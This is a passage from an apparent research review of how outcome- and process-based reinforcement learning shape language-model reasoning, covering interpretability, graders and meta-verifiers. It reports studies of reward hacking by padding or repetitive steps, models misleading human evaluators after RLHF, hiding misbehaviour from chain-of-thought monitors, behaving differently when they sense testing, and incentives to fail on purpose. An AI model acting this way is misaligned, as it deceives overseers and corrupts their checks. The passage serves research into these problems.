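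When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The substitute network may not match the original, so the researchers treated this path as a hypothesis. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, the change should have made no difference. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step path, so a model may use more than one strategy for a single answer.

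Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the same model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the total while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is valid but is not the method it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally.

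Newer models may be better at describing their own decisions. Liu and colleagues describe research in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors, although GPT-4o could not do this. Progress at reporting what mattered in a decision may not extend to describing the steps of a calculation, which is a different task.

Circuit tracing has also found a simple metacognitive mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that makes it respond that it has too little information. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this circuit, and the model answers. When asked about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model responded that Batkin plays chess. Unlike the error signal that Yuan and colleagues studied,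 this mechanism has been shown to control what the model does. But it depends on whether the name is familiar, so it can fail when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person.

The method has severe limits. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the computation. Anthropic estimated that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas a reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words. When the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence that it had, but their tools miss too much of the computation for this to be conclusive. These examples also don't show which stage of training produced the mechanisms found in the finished model.

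### Tracing a memorised answer

Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard maths tests even when reinforcement learning rewarded random or wrong answers. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve the problems, so Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that training had made the models better at recalling answers from their pretraining data. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, they used evidence from inside the models to explain the improvement.

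When given only the beginning of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorised the competition problems in MATH-500, but not those in the newer LiveMathBench. Training that rewarded wrong answers then made the memorised answers more probable and the full text, including the question, less probable. Llama and OLMo models showed neither pattern.

The researchers swapped activations between the model before and after training, and traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20. They restored the original weights in part of those layers and tested the model on questions it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. Accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 86% for MATH-500 and did not change for LiveMathBench.

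They then built an audit that weakens 50 neurons in this circuit, but only when a probe flags a question as probably memorised. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and none of 130 questions from LiveMathBench and the 2025 AIME. Weakening the neurons removed 19 of the 128 right answers, so at least some of the gains depended on recall. The model still answered the other 109 questions correctly, either because it reasoned its way to the answers or because it stored them in a way that the audit did not disrupt.

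This experiment doesn't show how much recall contributes when the rewards are accurate. But ordinary RLVR also reinforces correct answers that a model recalls, so it could strengthen a similar circuit in a model such as Mang and colleagues', which was often able to answer correctly without any reasoning.

### Interpretability in late 2026

Researchers may no longer need a substitute network to trace circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them directly through a model's own neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can describe what most neurons do and predict when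 they will be active.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that concepts in neural networks looked tangled mostly because of poor tools and older designs. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of this but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures. If they do, circuit tracing would become simpler and would avoid errors caused by mismatches between the substitute network and the original. Researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons together carry out a strategy over a long chain of thought.

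Another approach translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its response did not mention this. The training rewards good reconstruction and does not check whether the descriptions are true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

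These tools make it easier to find specific things that a model doesn't write down, such as a belief that it is being tested. They don't yet fully explain how it reached an answer, and at least one leading group no longer has that as its main aim. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for unwanted behaviour that models don't mention.

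### Changing the problem

Researchers can also learn about a strategy without looking inside the model, by choosing problems on which different strategies give different answers. Returning to the example of 16/64:

| Strategy | 16/64 | 26/65 | 13/39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by a common factor | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Strike out the shared digit | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/9 |
| Recall the answer to 16/64 | 1/4 | None to recall | None to recall |

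A wrong answer can be better evidence of a model's strategy than a right one. If a model correctly simplifies 26/65 to 2/5, simple recall becomes less likely, but the model could have either divided by the common factor or struck out the 6s. If it simplifies 13/39 to 1/9, it very likely struck out the 3s, because few other methods would produce that answer.

The same approach works for metacognitive strategies. Suppose one model checks its work whenever a problem looks hard, and another checks whenever its draft looks doubtful. Both will check more on hard problems. Planting an error in the draft for an easy problem distinguishes them, because only the second model would then check its work. Kou and colleagues ran this kind of test with arithmetic errors and found that OLMo-3 responded to the errors themselves.

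Planted information can also show where an answer comes from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* changed the value of a hint in either the prompt or the chain of thought, and measured how far each change moved the answer. As outcome-based training went on, the answer came to depend more on the hint in the prompt than on what the model had written about it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested vision-language models by adding wrong captions, which a model should reject if it examines the image. Faithfulness generally fell during outcome-based training, even without the wrong captions. Including altered examples in the training data made the models more robust to wrong captions, but faithfulness and accuracy still diverged.

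Researchers can test whether a strategy carries over by giving the model unfamiliar problems, as Puduppully and colleagues did with problems longer than those in the training data. New problems of a familiar type are a weaker test. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model chose well between forward and backward reasoning on such problems, but it may have been following a simple rule. Only a problem where that rule fails would show whether it was.

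### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

If a model passes enough tests of this kind, a reliabilist could argue that its inner workings no longer matter. Claude's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 is as good as the school method if it gives right answers. People also trust experienced doctors and pilots on their record, without examining their brains.

If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen problems without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 0.3% of problems drawn the same way. This limit may not hold for problems drawn differently, and even within the same set, any failures may all be on a rare kind of problem that the test missed.

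For example, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a very small model that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where the carry from the last column passes through all the others. If every digit is random, this happens in about one sum in 22,000, so a test of 1,000 random sums would have only about a 4% chance of including at least one.

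Looking inside a model can help researchers choose which tests to run. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, used probes and an intervention on the circuit to show that several language models predict each digit of a sum by checking only one column ahead for a carry. This rule usually works for sums of two numbers. In 445 + 455, however, the middle column adds up to only 9 before the carry from the last column, so a model using the rule would start its answer with 8 instead of 9. Researchers who know the rule can write sums on which it fails. The models failed where the rule predicts, on sums of several numbers with more complicated carries.

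Models can also behave differently in tests for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so, so a model might check its work more carefully in tests than in ordinary use. Tests can also miss abilities that a model still has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they examined for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. Asking a model for the knowledge would not show whether it had been removed or only hidden.

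Untested conditions are a particular problem for metacognitive strategies. A model needs to doubt its answer, change its method or decline to answer mainly when its usual methods stop working, and test designers are least likely to have anticipated those situations. Testing can rule out many bad strategies and establish that a model manages its reasoning well across a known range of problems. Confidence beyond that range requires an explanation of why the strategy works, and neither the text nor current tools provide a complete explanation for long chains of thought in the strongest models.

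## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

If a reward for right answers also reinforces lucky ones, developers can try rewarding the reasoning too. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), before the term RLVR was in use. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems in two ways. In process-based training, the model imitated full solutions written by people. In outcome-based training, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle.

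They measured final-answer error and trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains a mistake. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one:

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
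| Outcome-based | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two methods were almost equally accurate, but the reasoning behind the outcome-trained model's right answers was flawed far more often. In one example, the model calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right total for two days.

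The size of the gap is uncertain. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough. Imitating people differs from learning by trial and error in other ways, so scoring the steps may not explain the whole gap.

The reward models behind the table's last two rows were trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. (Reward models trained on human labels for individual steps did slightly better with the process-trained model, with a final-answer error of 14.1% and a trace error of 3.5%.) Even so, the answer-trained reward models' outputs matched human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, and their own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer independently. When they used such a reward model to choose the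 solutions for outcome-based training, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Training on answer labels had therefore produced a fairly good monitor of reasoning. The researchers warn that this may not happen outside maths, where a bad process can be useful. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

A reward model could also be used to decide when to abstain. Abstaining on the 30% of problems where the reward model had least confidence cut the error rate on the rest about fivefold for the process-trained model and threefold for the outcome-trained one. Sounder steps may have given the reward model better evidence about whether the answer was right.

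*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) studied such graders on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4. One reward model learned to predict these labels, and another learned to predict whether the final answer was right. To score a solution, the researchers multiplied the first model's estimates of the probability that each step was correct. One step that is probably wrong therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give a score of about 0.09.

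When the step-trained grader picked one of many solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems, 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. On newer science and maths exams, it picked correctly for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained grader and 61.3% for a majority vote. In a smaller experiment, both kinds of grader learned from identical solutions, and step labels still worked better. However, Lightman and colleagues did not use the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether doing so would improve its reasoning.

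### Rewarding the choice of strategy

A model can get every step right and still have chosen a poor strategy. Johnson and colleagues therefore propose two ways to teach models to choose well. One is to train in two stages, so that the model first learns to recognise which strategy, such as intellectual humility, a situation calls for, and then learns to carry it out. The other is to have the model state its strategy along with its output, and reward it only when both are right. In either case, the standard could be what a wise person would do, or whether the model's explanation for its choice is acceptable.

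The combined reward would treat four attempts to simplify 16/64 as follows:

| Stated strategy | What the model does | Answer | Reward for answer only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by a common factor | Divides | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Strike out the shared digit | Strikes out the sixes | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Divide by a common factor | Divides, but slips | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide by a common factor | Strikes out the sixes | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

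An openly bad strategy no longer earns anything, but a hidden one still does, because the stated strategy is also something the model writes.

A combined reward can also be hard to earn. Suppose a model picks the right strategy 10% of the time and then carries it out correctly 10% of the time. Only 1% of its attempts earn the reward, so a GRPO group of sixteen attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If the model trains on each skill separately, that chance is 81% at each stage. The two-stage method may suit models that are weak at both skills, but someone has to specify the right strategy for every training case.

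In support of the combined reward, Johnson and colleagues cite *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), in which Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained agents in simple simulated rooms to find the odd one out among four objects, such as the only green one. Some agents also learned to predict a short explanation of the relevant features or of why a choice was right or wrong. These agents succeeded over 90% of the time, whereas agents trained without explanations did little better than chance in three-dimensional rooms.

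In another experiment, the target differed from the other objects in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the same reward by attending to any of the three. The researchers then tested the agents in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one property chose by that property more than 85% of the time. The explanations had determined which of the equally rewarded strategies the agents learned.

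Explanations also helped agents learn to seek information. Lampinen and colleagues gave agents a wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, and three practice rounds to find out which feature mattered. Only the agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. But the reward never depended on the explanations, and no agent had to state a strategy, so the study supports rewarding both reasoning and answers only by analogy.

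In *Mirroring the Mind*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to the two-stage proposal with language models. They noticed that models often find the right answer and then discard it. When they asked Qwen3-4B to name the child of Caroline LeRoy's spouse, it worked out that she had married Daniel Webster and that he had a son, Fletcher. It then assumed that the child had to come from that marriage, which the question did not require, and replied that the documents contained no answer. According to a language-model judge, at least a third of a larger Qwen model's wrong answers on three sets of questions that require combining several facts came after it had derived the right one.

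Their method, Metacognitive Behavioral Tuning, starts with examples from a stronger model. Each example goes through five phases: understanding the question, planning, carrying out the plan while monitoring it, correcting mistakes and verifying the conclusion. The stronger model either writes the reasoning from scratch or rewrites the smaller model's attempt, adding a moment of doubt where the attempt went wrong. The smaller model imitates the examples and then undergoes GRPO with a reward for its answers alone. Qwen3-4B gave these results on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets:

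| Training before GRPO | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Responses that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 2,447 | 73 |
| Metacognitive examples written from scratch | 63.4% | 485 | 0 |
| Metacognitive rewrites of its own attempts | 63.6% | 739 | 1 |
| The stronger model's ordinary reasoning | 66.6% | 5,450 | 285 |

The metacognitive examples mainly improved the model's decisions about when to stop. They raised accuracy only slightly over GRPO alone, although the smallest model gained about 10 points on MuSiQue. On another of the three sets, they did not raise accuracy at all. The stronger model had the right answers when it wrote the examples, so the doubts in them were staged. Kim and colleagues taught the smaller model what noticing an error looks like, but used no examples in which the stronger model had to detect an error without having the answer.

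Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct-RL*, also began with imitation. Their examples mixed forward reasoning with critique of earlier steps and refinement, which means revising those steps. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, and the model did less critique and refinement than before:

| | Forward reasoning | Critique | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 65.4% | 31.9% | 2.7% |
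| After a reward for right answers | 73.4% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| After the full method | 54.0% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

To encourage more thorough reasoning, the researchers added a bonus for long responses. The model earned it by padding its responses with meaningless text, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then gave the bonus only for correct answers and penalised long wrong ones.

Xi and colleagues also started about half of the training attempts immediately after a mistake in an earlier solution, so the model had to find and repair the mistake to succeed. Critique is more likely to raise the chance of success after a mistake than after a correct step, so Barzilai and colleagues' analysis implies that training should favour it more. The full method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 7.2 points on Llama3.1-8B. Xi and colleagues made critique more useful by changing where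 the model started, without scoring the critique's content, so developers can sometimes encourage a metacognitive strategy without grading the reasoning.

### Scoring whole solutions

Mang and colleagues identified "miracle steps", in which a correct result appears without a derivation, and also trained a model to avoid them. Their rubric reward model compares a complete solution with a marking scheme written for that problem. It gives a graded score and deducts marks for logical flaws, including those on their list of false positives.

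Mang and colleagues measured success with Verified Pass@1024, which, like CoT-Pass@K, counts a right answer only if the reasoning is also sound. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 26.7% when trained with a reward for answers only and 62.6% when trained with the rubric reward. Miracle steps became 71% less common. The share of problems with at least one right answer, sound or not, also rose from about 58% to 84%, so the improvement did not come only from writing out the same solutions more carefully.

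However, the rubrics came from the same list of flaws that the researchers set out to reduce, so the results may be weaker evidence about flaws outside it. The same model's check of its answer to the reflection problem succeeded only by luck.

A simpler way to score the reasoning is to add the average score of its steps to the reward for the answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy. Across five sets of maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.9% after training with the answer reward alone and 47.3% with the blended reward. A small Llama model fell from 23.6% to 15.7%. The Qwen model's responses became longer and more repetitive, because easy, correct steps raise the average. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.90, and ten more trivial steps at 0.99 raise it to 0.95. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman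 and colleagues did, would not reward these extra steps, but it would favour solutions with fewer steps.

Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, uses the step scores to choose which attempts to train on. The model generates more attempts than training will use. Of those with right answers, PROF keeps the ones with the highest step scores. Of those with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or the ones with the lowest step scores. GRPO then rewards the remaining attempts for their answers alone. The Qwen model's average accuracy rose to 51.7% with the version that filters both groups by step score, and the Llama model's rose to 25.4% with the version that filters only the attempts with right answers this way.

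The filter is imprecise. Before training, 26.3% of the Qwen model's right answers had flawed reasoning, according to a Claude model. When PROF discarded half of the right answers, it removed 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas random selection would have removed 50%. About 18% of the right answers it kept therefore still had flawed reasoning.

After training, 6% of the right answers on test problems had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for the model trained on answers alone. Rewarding answers alone seems to have brought most of the improvement from 26.3%, though that figure may come from different problems.

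Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared several mixtures of step and answer rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on school-level word problems. A program rewarded each step whose calculation matched the reference solution, and penalised chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The researchers tested accuracy on 1,319 questions and examined the validity of the reasoning on 45:

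| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning. (The abstract says this reward produced more valid steps, which conflicts with the paper's results.) The model wrote long chains of mostly correct arithmetic that contradicted one another or digressed before returning to the right calculation. A reward for matching individual calculations does not require them to form an argument. Each reward had only one training run, and validity was assessed on only 45 questions, so the exact ranking could easily change in another experiment. Palandye and colleagues nevertheless provide a useful warning that a process-based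 reward can improve answers while making the reasoning worse.

### Training a model to assess its own proofs

A proof has no final number to check, so a reward for right answers cannot be used to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade them instead. Mathematicians gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. A model called the verifier then learned to write an analysis of the proof's flaws, followed by a score. If s is the mathematicians' score and v is the verifier's, the reward for a correctly formatted response was:

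reward = 1 − |v − s|

This reward depends only on the verifier's score, not on its analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that overlooks the omission, invents an algebra mistake and gives a score of 0.5 earns the full reward. This is a false positive in grading, since the verdict is right but the reason is wrong. Such lucky scores are common because the scale has only three points. A verifier that gives every proof 0.5 earns at least half the maximum reward each time.

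Shao and colleagues trained a second grading model, the meta-verifier, to catch flaws that the verifier had invented. Mathematicians scored the quality of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores by judging whether the reported flaws existed and justified the verdict. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right verdict with an invented flaw could receive no reward. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also produced these quality scores, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, even if they are no better.

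The researchers next trained a model to write proofs. At first, when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

reward = w1 × s + w2 × (1 − |a − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, a is the model's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the written self-assessment. The weights w1 and w2 were 0.76 and 0.24. If the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

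| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model earns more by admitting a flaw than by denying it, and more still by repairing the flaw before it submits the proof.

Giving the proof score more weight (w1 = 0.76) than the self-assessment score (w2 = 0.24) removes the incentive to fail on purpose. Suppose a model has a probability p below 0.5 of writing a perfect proof and will otherwise write a worthless one. If it tries and predicts failure, its average reward is w1 × p + w2 × (1 − p), or 0.24 + 0.52p. If it fails on purpose and says so, its reward is 0.24, so trying is better whenever p is above zero. With the weights reversed, a model with a 30% chance of success would average about 0.60 by trying and get 0.76 by failing on purpose.

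This reward does not teach calibration the way RLCR does, because the penalty is proportional to the gap between the two scores, not to its square. A model with a 70% chance of a perfect proof and a 30% chance of a worthless one does best by giving itself a score of 1, which averages 0.7 for accuracy, while a hedged score of 0.5 averages 0.5. The reward therefore favours committing to the more likely verdict, which is enough to decide whether to revise a proof.

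Shao and colleagues tested the trained model's self-assessment on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it, making up to eight attempts and stopping early if it gave itself full marks. The average quality of its proofs rose as the researchers allowed more revisions. When they ran this process 32 times per problem, the proofs that the model rated highest were much better than average. The researchers' own verifier judged quality in both tests.

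Mathematicians provided more independent evidence by marking the model's best proofs for past competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. The competition results also relied on a search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, so they do not show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed.

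In this system, a reward made the model monitor its own work and act on what it found. The model earned the reward for a whole argument, as with a proof in Lean, rather than for an answer alone.

### Grading the graders

The meta-verifier has the same weakness it was meant to correct in the verifier. It was rewarded for matching the mathematicians' scores, so it could also give the right score for a bad reason. Another model could check its reasons, but the developers would have to train that model too, and it could have the same weakness.

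The regress matters less if each grader has an easier task than the one below it. A grader may have to examine every step of a long proof to find a flaw, but it can concentrate on one passage to confirm a flaw that has already been reported. Shao and colleagues used this difference to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. A proof received a low score if enough analyses found flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

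Repetition helps only with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If a verifier has a 30% chance of detecting a flaw in each analysis, eight independent analyses have a 94% chance of finding it. But if the verifier does not understand why a step is wrong, all eight may miss the flaw and the proof will get full marks. The next verifier could then learn from that label.

Developers can also end the regress with a grader that does not learn. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders bring back the opacity and scope for gaming that automatic answer checks had removed, and proposes small programs that check whether each step satisfies a declared specification. A model cannot pass these checks through persuasive wording. But a specification usually covers the form of a step, such as the kind of result it should return, and a step can have the right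 form without being sensible. Lean's checks go further and establish that a proof is valid.

A learned grader may also acquire sound reasons without anyone grading those reasons. The grader in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* is rewarded only for its final verdicts, yet it also becomes better at judging individual steps. The method works only if the validity of the steps determines whether the solution is right and the grader needs its written reasoning to reach an accurate verdict. Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained reward models similarly learned to recognise correct steps. The argument about when outcome rewards favour sound reasoning thus applies to graders as well as to the models they grade.

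In DeepSeekMath-V2, human experts supplied the first labels for both graders and marked the final competition proofs. The chain of graders checking graders therefore ended with human judgement, which worked because mathematicians broadly agree on what a valid proof is.

### Reasoning written for a grader

The main objection to rewarding visible reasoning is that a model can raise its score by making its reasoning look better to the grader without improving it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit a grader's systematic flaws without reasoning any better.

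This kind of training can also make the grader's approval less informative. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and the grader approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. An approved attempt then has an 82% chance of being sound. If training teaches the model to write unsound attempts that the grader approves 80% of the time, that chance falls to 53%. The approval rate would meanwhile rise from 55% to 85%, and someone who looked only at that rate might conclude that the reasoning had improved.

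The repetitive steps in Ye and colleagues' blended training were easy to notice as gaming. A model that strikes out the sixes in 16/64 but has learned to write out a proper division would be harder to notice, because the grader would approve both the answer and the text. If the developers had not rewarded the text, the model might have written that it struck out the sixes, and a reader could have caught the mistake.

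One response is to use the grader more cautiously. PROF uses step scores only to select attempts for training, and the model's responses did not grow out of control, whereas they did with the blended reward. But selection still pushes the model somewhat towards whatever the grader scores highly, because more of it ends up in the training data. Shao and colleagues instead retrain their verifier on the new model's proofs, including those that a single analysis might wrongly pass. A particular trick is then less likely to keep working, provided that some part of the labelling process detects it.

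Another reply is that the chain of thought can become uninformative even when it is left out of the reward. Under outcome-based training, one small model's written reasoning shrank to a placeholder copied from its instructions. Uesato and colleagues argue that process-based feedback favours steps that people can understand, whereas rewarding outcomes may favour a strategy that nobody can follow. Developers can also reward the connection between the text and the answer, as in the experiments that added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. However, a model might find ways to game those measures too.

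Uesato and colleagues also point out that an assistant rewarded for how satisfied its users are at the end of a long series of conversations can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Process-based feedback can reduce this risk. If people judge each action when it happens, and later ratings don't affect the reward for that action, the assistant gains nothing by using it to change what those people will want later. This argument applies more to actions in the world than to steps in a calculation, and it assumes that the people judging an action can tell whether it is good.

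How serious the objection is depends on what people need the reasoning for. A student reading a worked solution needs valid steps, even if the model found the answer in some other way, so training the model to write better steps helps the student. A developer looking for signs of cheating or recall needs the text to show how the model reached its answer, and a reward for good-looking steps can remove those signs. Developers can partly meet both needs by grading the finished argument but not the working that precedes it. DeepSeek similarly applied R1's helpfulness reward only to the final summary. But the same network writes both texts, so habits it learns for the graded argument may still spread to the ungraded working.

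## Judgement on problems without a checkable answer

People agree much less about how to settle a family quarrel or plan for an uncertain future than mathematicians do about whether a proof is valid. Johnson and colleagues call such problems intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation do not solve them. One of their examples is Willa, whose children are arguing about money. She has to weigh what each child wants now against their relationship in the long run, and no common scale measures both. Another is Ron, a political consultant who cannot list everything that might happen before an election, let alone give each possibility a probability.

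Neither problem has an answer key. Anyone writing one for Willa would first have to decide which value matters more, which is the question she faces. Ron will eventually learn who won, but his candidate could win despite poor planning or lose despite good planning. Because each election happens only once, a model can't compare the results of sixteen attempts, as it can with a maths problem.

Johnson and colleagues argue that people handle problems without a checkable answer through perspectival metacognition, a set of strategies for coordinating different views of a situation. These include intellectual humility (awareness of what one does and does not know), seeking other people's perspectives, balancing their interests, and adapting to context by noticing how a case differs from others. Checking a calculation is also metacognition, but they do not count it as perspectival because it serves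 tasks with a clear standard of accuracy. A model could therefore become very good at checking its algebra without learning to notice when it has overlooked someone's interests.

The term's boundaries are open to dispute. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, criticised an earlier definition for covering only thinking about one's own thinking. They argued that wisdom also needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Johnson and colleagues' definition explicitly includes other people's perspectives.

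### Approval as the outcome

Without an answer key, the outcome that developers reward is usually approval, from people or from a reward model, so training encourages a model to balance viewpoints only to the extent that judges like balanced responses. Suppose that 60% of judges approve of advice telling Willa's children to compromise, and 40% approve of advice to divide the money strictly by what each child is owed. The first response earns 0.6 on average and the second 0.4, so a response that explains both positions and asks what the children care about earns the most only if more than 60% of judges approve of it.

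Approval can also rise without any improvement in the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks that do have right answers, so that they could compare approval with correctness. In one task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model that predicted human judgements. They tried two versions, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, the researchers rewarded a small coding model if its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code in a hurry.

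People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
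| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers better, inventing more convincing evidence and contradicting itself less. The trained coding model's programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

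When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the approval-based training. Most of the damage therefore came from the gap between approval and correctness, not from rewarding outcomes as such. Nobody could run this comparison on a problem like Willa's, because it has no correct answer to check approval against.

The models in that experiment had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. More recent evidence is kinder to approval. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm throughout, and varied only the prompts and the reward. They measured accuracy on MATH-500 and the quality of open-ended responses on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On both of these, another language model compares each response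 with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons won:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths prompts, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
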